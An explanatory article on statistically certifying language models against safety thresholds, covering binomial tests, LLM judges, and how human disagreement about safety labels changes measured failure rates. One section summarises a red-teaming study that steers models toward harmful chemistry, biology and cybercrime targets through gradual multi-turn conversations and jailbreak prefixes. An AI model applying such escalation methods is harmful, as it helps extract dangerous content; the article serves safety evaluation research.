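# Certifying language models against safety thresholds when human labels disagree

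## What it means to certify a model against a threshold

Statistical certification is a way to support the claim that a language model rarely gives unsafe responses. An evaluator draws prompts at random, collects the model's responses, labels each as safe or unsafe, and runs a statistical test on the number of unsafe ones. If that number is low enough, the evaluator certifies that the model's rate of unsafe responses is below an agreed limit. The procedure has a known risk of passing a model that should have failed.

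The method needs no access to a model's internals, so outsiders can apply it to commercial systems. It also allows for some failures. In *Lumos*, which presents a programming language for writing such tests, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that isolated failures are inevitable over so large a space of prompts, and that practical certification must therefore be probabilistic. Their example target is that a model responds safely to a prompt from a "harm-eliciting" distribution with probability at least 0.99.

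Certification concerns a model's failure rate, θ, which is the share of its responses, over a stated distribution of prompts, that are truly unsafe under a stated definition. The rate depends on both the distribution and the definition. For example, a model that almost never misbehaves on everyday questions may fail often on prompts written to break it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) points out that a new way of eliciting responses or a new scoring rule changes the harm rate even when the model stays the same.

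The evaluator then picks a threshold, α, the failure rate below which the model is to pass. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set up the test in the standard form:

- null hypothesis: θ ≥ α (the model fails too often)
- alternative: θ < α

The evaluator certifies a model by rejecting the null hypothesis, and can make two kinds of error. False certification (a Type I error) means certifying a model whose failure rate is at or above the threshold. The evaluator fixes the permitted probability of this error, ζ, in advance. Missed certification (a Type II error) means failing to certify a model whose failure rate is below the threshold. Feng and colleagues note that false certification can put an unsafe model into use, and missed certification can keep a safe and useful one out of use.

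If ζ is 5% and an evaluator tested a hundred models that were all exactly at the threshold, about five would earn certificates, and all five certificates would be false. The share of certified models that are unsafe can therefore be much higher than ζ.

### Why the claim of safety carries the burden of proof

The null hypothesis could instead be that the model is safe. Suppose the threshold is a 5% failure rate and the evaluator labels two of ten responses unsafe. A model with a failure rate of exactly 5% would produce two or more failures in ten responses about 8.6% of the time. That is too often to reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% significance level, so a model that failed on a fifth of its test would pass. A developer who wanted a pass would also do best to test as little as possible.

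The null hypothesis is θ ≥ α, so the developer has to collect enough evidence to make it implausible that the model is unsafe. Ten clean responses out of ten are not enough when the threshold is 5%, because a model at that threshold would produce them about 60% of the time.

Kaur compares this to medicine. Early drug approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. The failures that followed, including thalidomide, led to the modern requirement that a trial be large enough to detect the harm in question. Likewise, the lack of a certificate does not show that a model is unsafe, because the test may have been too short.

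### The exact binomial test

Let X be the number of failures among n responses. If the evaluator draws the prompts independently from the stated distribution, and each response has a settled label, then X follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and θ. Of the models that should fail certification, one with θ = α is the most likely to have a low count. So the evaluator computes the probability of X or fewer failures at θ = α, and certifies the model if that probability is at most ζ.

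When α and ζ are both 5%, a model at the threshold gives n safe responses in a row with probability 0.95^n. This is 0.0510 for 58 responses, just above 5%, and 0.0485 for 59. So the smallest failure-free sample that is enough for a certificate is 59 labelled responses.

With 100 responses, the evaluator may allow at most one failure, even though 5% of 100 is five. If the failure rate is exactly at the threshold, the probability of no failures is 0.0059 and the probability of exactly one is 0.0312, for a total of 0.0371, which is within the limit. Allowing two failures would add 0.0812 and bring the total to 0.1183, far over the limit.

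| Labelled responses | Failures allowed | Chance of certifying a model with θ = 5% | Chance of missing a model with θ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.85% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.00% | 24% |
| 100 | 1 | 3.71% | 26% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.92% | 3.6% |

The last column is the reason to label more than 59 responses. The shortest test turns away nearly half of the models that are five times safer than the threshold demands, while 181 responses bring that down to about one in 28. (The step from 93 to 100 makes things slightly worse for a good model, because it gets seven more chances to fail and no further allowance.)

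Many papers report a confidence interval instead of a test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the same binomial sums as the test. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer, equals the permitted error. A model passes when that upper end is no higher than α. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% error on the upper side, so after n responses with no failures its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). This is 6.1% after 59 clean responses, and it takes 72 to get under 5%.

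Approximations cause a similar problem. For their baseline test on human labels alone, Feng and colleagues approximate the binomial distribution with a normal one. At these settings, their formula would certify a model after 52 clean responses, but a model at the threshold would pass that test 6.9% of the time. They acknowledge that the approximation may be less precise when failures are rare and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds instead.

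Stricter thresholds need many more labels. With no failures allowed and ζ at 5%, the required number is roughly 3/α. Kaur gives 299 prompts for a rate of 1%, and the formula behind that figure gives 2,995 for 0.1%. These are minimums, and allowing any failures would raise them.

### Who supplies the labels

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows which responses are failures. In practice, the evaluator relies on a reference label, the single or combined human label that the evaluation treats as correct. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's responses. A judge can label far more responses than any team of people could. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries, more than three million responses for a single model.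 It counts a response as harmful if the judge scores it at 0.75 or higher.

Judges make mistakes, so treating their labels as the truth would invalidate the guarantee. The usual solution is to have people label a small sample and the judge label a large one. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels. They use the small sample to estimate the judge's true positive rate (the probability that it flags an unsafe response) and false positive rate (the probability that it flags a safe one). They then correct the test on the large sample for both rates, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

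The evaluator therefore checks the judge against the human label but does not check the human label itself. Feng and colleagues assume that the true label is "a deterministic function of the response/query", so each prompt and response has one right answer, regardless of who is asked or when. They model the judge's label as random and assume that the small human-labelled sample records the right answers.

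Treating the labels as correct does no harm for a task such as checking arithmetic, but it may do a lot for safety, where a single disagreement can change the result. In the binomial example, suppose one person labels 100 responses and finds one failure, so the model passes. A colleague agrees about 99 of the responses but thinks one more is unsafe. The model now has two failures and does not pass. The test cannot settle which of them is right, because it takes the labels as given.

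In their discussion of limitations, Feng and colleagues call the extension to subjective tasks such as safety alignment "a non-trivial frontier". They say that human disagreement may require future models to treat the truth as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that defines failure but that nobody observes directly. But they already validate their method on subjective tasks, using two collections of toxic or hateful text and SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements about model responses. In each case they take the human annotations as the truth. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that the certificate holds relative to those labels, biases included, and that "statistical validity should not be conflated with objective moral correctness".

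This assumption is common in other methods too. Nazeri and colleagues assume access to a "safety oracle", a function that marks any text as harmful or harmless, and note that doing so is standard in offline evaluation. Their oracle may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a team of human moderators. The proofs hold for all three, but the same model could score quite differently under each.

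### A certificate for harm in conversation

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) is an example in which the judge does all the labelling. Most attacks on a model's safety training used to consist of a single prompt. This paper instead estimates how often a conversation, in which a user can approach a forbidden subject by harmless-looking steps, ends in a dangerous answer.

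They start from 68 harmful targets in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, such as instructions for making a toxin. For each target, they use language models to write 100 related but milder queries, then form a graph by linking queries that are close but not nearly identical in meaning. A path through the graph is a plausible conversation. They define several probability distributions over sequences of five queries. One picks queries at random and sometimes puts a jailbreak text (an instruction meant to defeat the safety training) before them. Another adapts to the model's responses and tends to move to a milder query after a refusal. For each target and distribution, they sample 50 conversations and run them on the model under test. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labels the responses, and a conversation counts as a failure if GPT-4o judges that any response in it reveals the harmful target. They use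 the number of failures to compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of failure.

The results for six models from 2024 and 2025 vary widely. On cybercrime targets with jailbreak texts, the median interval is 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0% to 7.1% for Amazon's Nova Premier. Nova Premier's interval corresponds to no failures in 50 conversations, the best possible result at that sample size. Even if the whole 5% error allowance were placed on the upper side, the limit would only fall to 5.8%. So 50 conversations can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, which is how Wang and colleagues mainly use the design, but they can never certify a failure rate below 5% for a single target and distribution.

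The labels are a more basic limit. Wang and colleagues define a catastrophic response as one that the judge function flags. They justify using GPT-4o as the judge by citing earlier studies that used language models this way, but they report no comparison of its labels with human ones. For a given target, the guarantee is therefore that, with 95% confidence, the interval contains the probability that GPT-4o flags at least one response in a five-query conversation drawn from the stated distribution. The interval doesn't account for any difference between that probability and how often the model really gives catastrophic answers. If the judge misses dangerous answers, the model looks safer than it is. False alarms make it look less safe, and they accumulate over a conversation. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time, would flag almost 10% of harmless five-response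 conversations.

Some of the same researchers make this point in *Lumos*, where they rewrite this certificate in their programming language. Chaudhary and colleagues concede that certification results are "inherently sensitive" to the judge's accuracy and that flawless judges for subjective properties remain an open problem. They leave improving judges to separate research, which is reasonable when designing a programming language that can call whichever judge is best at the time. It is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to act on the interval, since the judge's accuracy determines what the interval measures.

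Newer work on conversations also uses machine labels. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a model stays safe over multiple turns when an attacker may change up to five characters of each message. The theory assumes a function that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. In the experiments, this function is a detector that looks for typical refusal phrases and a list of unsafe keywords.

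## How much people disagree about what is safe

A certificate takes its labels as given, so it matters how often a second person would have given the same labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of responses that two raters label alike. When failures are rare, chance alone tends to make raw agreement high. Two people who each flag 5% of responses at random will agree on about 90%, because both will label most responses "safe".

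Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this. Let p_o be the raw agreement, and let p_e be the agreement to expect if both raters kept their own rates of flagging but picked responses independently of each other. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. In each row below, two raters label 100 responses and disagree about ten of them, five in each direction.

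| Both flag | Neither flags | Only one flags | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 89 | 10 | 90% | 88.7% | 0.11 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the top row of the table, when one rater flags a response, the other also flags it nine times in ten. This falls to one time in two when the raters share five flags, and to one in six when they share only one. A model near a 5% threshold belongs in the lower half of the table, where two raters can agree on 90% of responses and still rarely flag the same failures.

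Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the threshold α) also corrects for chance, but is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the responses. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can treat small differences between ratings as less serious than large ones. For two raters and a yes-or-no label, it is close to κ in large samples.

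*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows how κ can be low for a rare label even when raw agreement is high. The researchers generated scenarios in which an AI agent sends a message or takes some other action for a user, and recruited 599 people online to compare pairs of these actions. The annotators also marked whether each action leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed. Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time, but κ was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Annotators marked omissions on just 16.5% of responses, so they would agree about omissions about 72% of the time by chance alone.

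Tamber and colleagues attribute the low κ largely to this base rate. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't make the omission labels more reliable. Their figures imply that when one annotator marks an omission, a second also marks it only about 27% of the time, compared with about 81% for leaks. This rate is the relevant measure for certification because a certificate counts flags.

Majority votes did somewhat better. The researchers carefully labelled 30 of the pairs themselves, 60 responses in all, and compared their labels with the crowd's majority. Agreement (κ) was 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. With so few responses, each figure could easily be off by 0.2 or more.

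### The DICES conversations

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is enough for a majority vote but not enough to measure how a population splits. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected many more ratings for two sets of conversations. Both sets came from about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer in at most five turns.

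The larger set has 990 conversations, drawn separately from three levels of adversariality. The smaller set has 350, drawn evenly from conversations already labeled "safe" or "unsafe", some by experts and some by an earlier crowd. The share of unsafe ratings in either set therefore depends partly on the sampling and does not estimate how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

The larger set had 173 raters in the United States and India. Each rated only part of it, which gave 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. For the smaller set, 123 raters in the United States, recruited for balance across age and ethnic groups, each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation and 36,400 in total.

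Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to safety questions about the chatbot's last response, 16 in the smaller set and 24 in the larger. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the verdict was "unsure". In the smaller set, just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

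The scoring rule makes the overall verdict sensitive to rare mistakes. A rater who answers 16 questions about each conversation, with an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each, would call about 15% of entirely harmless conversations unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues report a high level of disagreement within the crowd. The totals alone don't show this, since 60% and 33% could also arise if everyone agreed about which third of the conversations was unsafe. Each of the 350 conversations in the smaller set also had a label from one of Google's in-house safety experts, which a pool of five others then verified. This label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's "safe" in 30%, and the reverse was true in 4%. The failure rate was therefore about 26 percentage points higher by the experts' labels than by the crowd's,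 a gap too large for any realistic threshold to accommodate.

In these data, which group of raters agreed most depends on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with one another most by a standard reliability measure, but white raters agreed most by the share of raters choosing the most popular answer. The two measures can rank groups differently when one group gives the same answer most of the time, because this raises both raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance.

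### Agreement in newer datasets

Evaluators also use human labels to check LLM judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from five model families on 2,303 pairs of responses. Trained annotators had decided which response in each pair was safer, or that the two were tied. The judges matched the human verdict 62% to 71% of the time. The range across judges varied by type of harm:

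| Type of harm | Pairs | Agreement with human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 1,152 | 66–78% |
| Sexually explicit | 484 | 47–73% |
| Toxicity | 428 | 64–70% |
| Misinformation | 131 | 50–61% |
| Self-harm | 108 | 47–59% |

Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, where nearly every judge did best and where the two specialist annotators agreed with each other 97% of the time. If the five categories counted equally, the larger Llama 3 model, one of the top judges, would drop from 71% to 65%. These figures aren't comparable with agreement on a safe-or-unsafe label, because the judges were comparing two responses and had three answers to choose from. When two responses were equally safe, the researchers encouraged annotators to pick the better-quality one, whereas the judges' prompt called for "tie". That difference alone may explain some of the mismatch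 between judges and annotators.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages and had GPT-4o label each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then checked 3,000 of the responses. The average κ between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64. It ranged from 0.56 on deliberately tricky prompts to 0.71 on requests for harmful instructions, and from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. On a subset that more than one person labelled, κ between annotators was 0.67, so GPT-4o agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, since GPT-4o and an annotator can make the same mistake.

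Responses seem harder to label than prompts. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten annotators per item read the relevant safety rule and decided whether the item broke it. A language model had generated the benchmark's own labels. Individual annotators matched those labels on 88.1% of the basic prompts but on 72.6% of the responses. A majority of the ten matched the label on 82.7% of the responses.

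Agreement also depends heavily on how researchers choose their items. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a κ of 0.55 for safe-or-unsafe labels on 225 prompts. The dataset targets borderline cases, which the researchers found among the mistakes of a strong safety classifier. When people relabeled the prompts, 27.5% received a different label from the one in WildGuardMix, the source of the prompts. By contrast, two annotators for *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a dataset that includes images, agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 items even though they had four options: allow, warn, review or refuse. Almost two-thirds of those agreements were on "allow".

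### The labels that certification experiments take as the truth

In their experiments on SafeRLHF, Feng and colleagues treated the human annotations as correct. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports how well the labellers agreed on a related dataset, also built at Peking University. More than 70 crowdworkers gave about 334,000 labels to some 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. They were to mark a pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

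The agreement rate on the safety label was 81.68%. With 55.36% of the labels "unsafe", chance agreement would be about 51%. If the agreement rate refers to pairs of workers, κ is roughly 0.63, which is respectable for this kind of task. But two workers would then have given opposite labels to the same answer nearly one time in five, which is a lot when the threshold is 5%.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) changed the labeling procedure for *PKU-SafeRLHF*, their later and more detailed dataset, by having over 28 annotators work jointly with an AI model. They say this made the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails. That consistency is useful for training a classifier, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are correct. If annotators see the model's suggestion before they decide, two of them can agree simply because both followed it.

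### Four causes of disagreement

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) traces disagreement in ratings of offensive and toxic text to factors such as insufficient context, slang, loose definitions, and the raters' own beliefs and expertise. Separating four causes is useful for certification because each calls for a different remedy.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Suppose a model opens with an apology and a refusal, but its last paragraph explains how to get into a neighbour's email account. A rater in a hurry reads only the opening and marks the response safe, but would mark it unsafe on a second, slower reading.

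Even a careful rater may lack context. The largest safe dose of a common painkiller is routine information for a nurse, but it may be dangerous for someone who said earlier in the conversation that they wanted to die. Raters who see only the last exchange have to guess who is asking. PrivacyAlign's annotators had a similar problem when they judged omissions. They saw the agents' two responses but not the long record of what the agents had looked up, so they mostly judged what was missing from one response by what the other contained.

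Raters who have all the context they need can still disagree when their instructions are vague. Suppose a model gives a neutral, factual account of how a pyramid scheme recruits its victims. The account is safe if "unsafe" means adding to the risk, but it may be unsafe if the word covers anything that could help a fraudster. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes this pattern in PKU-SafeRLHF. Under a stricter rubric, the labels that flipped were mainly on borderline responses with neutrally framed facts that someone could misuse. The paper attributes these flips to a difference in policy, not random noise.

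In a smaller example, the IndicSafe guidelines say annotators should choose "ambiguous" when unsure, but also "unsafe" if a response feels 60/40 unsafe, so an annotator who is 60% sure a response is unsafe could follow either rule. A clear refusal also fits the definitions of both "safe" and "refusal". Confusion between those two labels lowers κ but would not affect a certificate, because neither counts as a failure.

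Raters also disagree because of lasting differences in their values or experience. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a politician, and the model writes one that portrays the politician as a habitual liar. Raters with the same context and the same clear rule against demeaning content may still disagree about whether the joke is demeaning. Zhang and Çöltekin describe a real social media post joking that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three raters called it offensive, three called it inoffensive, and nobody chose the middle option.

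### Why agreement figures do not reveal the cause

Take the pair of raters in the first table who each flag ten responses out of 100 and have five flags in common, for a κ of 0.44. At least three accounts fit those numbers:

- Twenty responses are unsafe, and each rater carelessly misses half of them at random.
- Five responses are unsafe and both raters catch them all, but each also flags five harmless ones by mistake.
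- Both raters are careful. They agree about five responses, but one also objects to five jokes about religion and the other to five sexual remarks.

The failure rate is 20% in the first account and 5% in the second. The third has no failure rate until someone decides whose objections count. Raw agreement and κ are the same in all three, and collecting more labels of the same kind from the same two people would not make them differ between accounts.

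Repeat ratings would help distinguish careful raters who disagree from careless ones. If the raters label the same responses again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers, the careful pair should each flag the same ten as before. A careless rater would flag about ten again, but only about half would be the same ones. Repeat ratings would not show whether careless raters were missing failures or raising false alarms. To find out, the evaluator needs adjudication, a more careful review that settles each label under a stated protocol. Among the 85 responses that neither rater flagged, reviewers should find about five failures if the raters had been missing them, and none if they had been raising false alarms.

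Repeat ratings can also make raters look more consistent than they are, because raters may remember their first answers. Someone who reads a vague rule in a particular way will probably read it the same way next month, so a stable answer does not establish a difference in values. The evaluator can test for other causes by rewriting the rule, or by showing some raters the whole conversation and others only the last exchange, and checking whether the disagreement shrinks. Disagreement that remains after clear rules, full context and a second look is the most likely to reflect a lasting difference between people.

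This kind of repeat test is easy to run on machines. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked their model judges the same questions more than once. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts. A smaller Mistral model changed none but agreed with the human verdict only 65% of the time, so random variation cannot explain its mismatches. DICES cannot be used to test people this way, because each of the 104 raters in the smaller set judged each conversation only once.

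Aroyo and colleagues looked for other signs of carelessness and removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The timing rule is sensible, but the rule about identical labels could also remove someone who sincerely found everything acceptable, which is the kind of view the dataset was meant to record. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

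Having many raters per response gives some indirect evidence of whether disagreements are random slips. In BabelSafe, individual annotators disagreed with the benchmark's label on 27.4% of responses. If these had all been independent slips, equally likely on every response, a majority of ten annotators would have matched the label about 89% of the time, but it matched only 82.7% of the time. Most annotators therefore probably shared a tendency to disagree with the label on some responses. The language model that produced the label may have been wrong, or people may have read the rule differently from the model.

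A comment's wording can also help predict how much raters will disagree about it. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to do this from the text alone, and on their three datasets the best rank correlations with the actual spread of ratings were between 0.31 and 0.45. These correlations are modest, but if disagreement came only from slips made at the same rate on every comment, the wording would not predict it.

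They also propose an "opposition index" to distinguish opposed camps from scattered ratings. It is twice the smaller of the shares choosing the low and high ends of a scale, multiplied by the share not choosing the middle. The three-against-three split over the April Fools' post scores 1, the maximum, while ratings spread evenly over a three-point scale score 0.44. The index needs a graded scale to make this distinction, because a yes-or-no label has no middle. On such a label it reduces to twice the minority's share, so two equal camps with firm views get about the same score as raters who answer at random.

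Every rater in the smaller DICES set saw every conversation, so researchers can also check whether each rater is consistent across conversations. If strictness is a trait of the rater, someone who is stricter than average on one half of the set should also be stricter on the other half. Aroyo and colleagues explored multilevel models, which can estimate how strict individuals and groups tend to be. A consistent tendency may reflect a repeated misreading of the instructions or a sincere view, so the models work best alongside the experiments with clearer rules and fuller context.

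## What the "true label" can mean when raters disagree

If careful people label the same response differently, an evaluator has to decide what a certificate should count as a failure. A common proposal is that every response has a true label that nobody observes, and that each human label is an imperfect reading of it. The argument for this starts from premises that are hard to reject:

1. A certificate is a claim about a failure rate.
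2. Labels define failure: a response is a failure if its correct label is "unsafe".
3. Careful raters sometimes give the same response different labels.
4. When two labels conflict, at most one of them is correct.

The evaluator therefore can't assume that any single observed label is the truth. Treating the truth as a latent variable requires a further premise, that each response has exactly one correct label, whether or not any rater gives it. Knowing that a response has at most one correct label isn't enough, because it may have none.

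The extra premise is easy to overlook because the calculations run without it. Software that fits a latent-variable model to conflicting labels will estimate a true label for every response, even if the raters disagreed about a question with no right answer.

### When a response has one correct label

Suppose a response counts as unsafe if following it could injure someone. A model tells a user that bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner work better when mixed. Four of five raters pass the response because it reads like ordinary household advice, but the fifth knows that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The fifth rater is right, and the other four would probably agree if shown the chemistry. In this case the response has a true label, so it makes sense to speak of a rater's error rate.

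Two fully informed raters may disagree about whether the joke that portrays a politician as a habitual liar is demeaning, and more information would not change either rater's mind. Even if one of them is right, as some philosophers would insist, the evaluator could not find out which. Nobody could therefore measure a true positive rate against that truth, or check a certificate that relied on it.

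Many disputes fall between these cases because the raters lack context or the rule is vague. According to the workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, either problem can leave a task without a single correct answer. An evaluator can often fix this by adding context or clarifying the rule, but the response then has one correct label only because of the evaluator's choice.

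### Four definitions of failure

An evaluator who wants to certify a model despite all this can choose among at least four definitions.

The failure rate can be the share of responses that are actually unsafe, as with the cleaning products. Raters can then be wrong, and adding more of them helps only if most tend to be right. One chemist's label may be more accurate than a crowd's. This definition supports the most ambitious certificate, that the model rarely gives advice that could injure someone, but the evaluator needs some way to establish the facts for at least a sample of responses.

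Alternatively, a failure can be defined as a response that a stated adjudication protocol would label unsafe. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, take this approach to subjective tasks. Their estimator is for projects in which experts review only some of the human labels. They define the truth as the label that the protocol would assign, not as an externally verifiable objective truth. They say that claims about an objective property also require the assumption that the protocol captures that property.

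Under this definition, the latent variable is the label the reviewers would give each response, and it is hidden only because they never review most responses. The definition requires the protocol to determine a single label for each response. Chew and Williams assume that each adjudicated label equals the target label. If two panels could follow the same written protocol and reach opposite verdicts on the joke, the protocol doesn't determine its label, and the evaluator has to specify which panel's label to use.

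Adjudication can change the result even when raters agree unusually well. For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether AI guardrails respect authorization, three annotators with security experience labelled 200 cases as lawful or forbidden. Working separately but with a shared guideline, they all agreed on 186 cases. After discussing the other 14, they overturned three majority labels, or 1.5% of all cases. That change is trivial for most purposes but could decide whether a model is certified at a 2% threshold.

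The other two definitions use the rating distribution, the shares of a stated population of raters who would give each label to a response. Under these definitions, raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. Evaluators can ask only some of the raters, but a large enough survey would reveal the distribution. One option is to call a response a failure if at least a share τ of the population would flag it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) develops a framework that uses such a cutoff. Data about the raters cannot determine the cutoff, and an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, calls it a policy decision.

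The last option is to take the share of raters who object to each response and average it over all responses, with no cutoff. This mean share is the probability that a randomly chosen rater would flag a randomly chosen response. So an evaluator who gets one label per response, each from a freshly drawn rater, can apply the exact binomial test unchanged. The resulting certificate is about the mean share, though people may well misread it as being about the majority's view of each response.

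### One hundred responses, four failure rates

Suppose the threshold is 8% and the model's responses divide as follows. For now, we assume that the 100 responses are perfectly representative and the shares are exact.

| Number of responses | Raters who flag each one |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 95% |

The failure rate depends on the definition:

| A response fails if... | Calculation | Failure rate | Below 8%? |
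|---|---|---|---|
| at least 30% of raters flag it (τ = 0.3) | 4 + 4 + 2 | 10% | no |
| a majority flags it | 4 + 2 | 6% | yes |
| at least 90% flag it (τ = 0.9) | 2 | 2% | yes |
| no cutoff (mean share) | 4 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.95 | 5.5% | yes |

The model and the raters are the same in every row. Even changing "at least 30%" to "more than 30%" would drop four responses and bring the top row down to 6%. Guerdan and colleagues use both wordings. The formula in the earlier version of their paper counts a response that exactly meets the cutoff, but their software documentation describes a share above it.

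The mean share is the average of the failure rates at all cutoffs between 0 and 1. In this example the failure rate is 10% for cutoffs up to 0.3, 6% from there to 0.6, 2% from there to 0.95, and zero above that, so the mean share is 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.35 × 2% = 5.5%. The mean share limits the failure rate at any particular cutoff τ only loosely, to at most the mean share divided by τ. A mean share of 5.5% therefore allows up to 11% of responses to fail at a cutoff of 0.5. The mean share also treats ten responses that each offend a tenth of raters the same as one response that offends all of them.

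The ratings alone don't determine the failure rate under the other two definitions. If the disputed responses contain factual errors that only some raters can spot, all ten might be failures, and there could be more among the 90 that nobody flagged. If the objections rest on a misunderstanding, there might be no failures. An adjudication panel could uphold any number of the objections.

With a real sample of 100 responses, the evaluator would also have to allow for chance. When ζ is 5% and the threshold is 8%, the exact test permits at most three failures in 100, so the evaluator could certify the model only under the 90% cutoff. To certify it by majority, the evaluator would need more than 500 responses at the same 6% failure rate.

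Because the definitions give such different answers, the evaluator should choose one before seeing the ratings. Otherwise a developer can try several and report whichever one the model passes. The choice should depend on the type of harm. A low cutoff makes sense for dangerous mistakes that few people would notice, and a high one might suit rude language in a product for adults. For medical advice, using the general population's opinions would be odd if the facts are available.

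### Separate failure rates for different groups

A single failure rate for the whole population can hide consistent objections by one group. Suppose the raters form two equal groups, and the four responses that 30% of raters flag are jokes about a religion. In the first group, 60% of raters flag each joke, while nobody in the second group does. The groups agree on all other responses. If the majority in each group decides what counts as a failure, the failure rate is 10% for the first group and 6% for the second. The model therefore meets the 8% threshold for the population as a whole but not for the first group.

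Smaller groups have even less influence. If a group makes up a fifth of the population, all of its members could object to a response and it could still be safe by majority. To address this, the evaluator can report a rate for each group or require every group's rate to be below the threshold.

Both remedies require choosing which groups to count and having enough raters in each. The 104 raters in the smaller DICES set give a good estimate of the overall split on a conversation, but not a precise estimate within each combination of age and ethnicity. Statistical models of group differences can help by combining information across conversations.

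### What a forced choice conceals

So far, the rating distribution has recorded one answer per rater. This format, called forced choice, is a problem when a rater thinks more than one answer is reasonable. A rater who can see the politician joke either way still has to choose "safe" or "unsafe". Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a response set instead, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. For a safety question, the possible sets are "unsafe" alone, "safe" alone, and both.

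Guerdan and colleagues model a forced-choice answer as the outcome of three steps. A rater has a stable response set, which is the set they would consistently give if they were careful. They may then make an error and arrive at a different set. Finally, if the set has more than one answer in it, they pick one. In matrix form,

o = F(E s)

Here, s lists the share of raters with each stable set, E contains the probabilities of moving from one set to another by mistake, and F contains the probabilities of picking each answer from a given set. The result, o, lists the share of raters who pick each answer.

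Suppose that, for one response, 20% of raters consider only the label "unsafe" reasonable, 50% only "safe", and 30% both. If 4% of the "safe" raters misread the response and switch to "unsafe", the shares become 22%, 48% and 30%. If a third of those who accept both labels then choose "unsafe", they add 10 percentage points, so 32% of all raters flag the response, compared with 30% without the misreadings.

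But the same 30% could also come from a population in which 30% of raters considered only "unsafe" reasonable and the other 70% considered only "safe" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make errors, forced-choice answers determine the distribution of response sets only if the task is "fully specified", with an answer available for every admissible set. A yes-or-no question becomes fully specified if it has a "maybe" option and the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. An "unsure" option differs because a rater can be unsure and still believe that only one answer is right.

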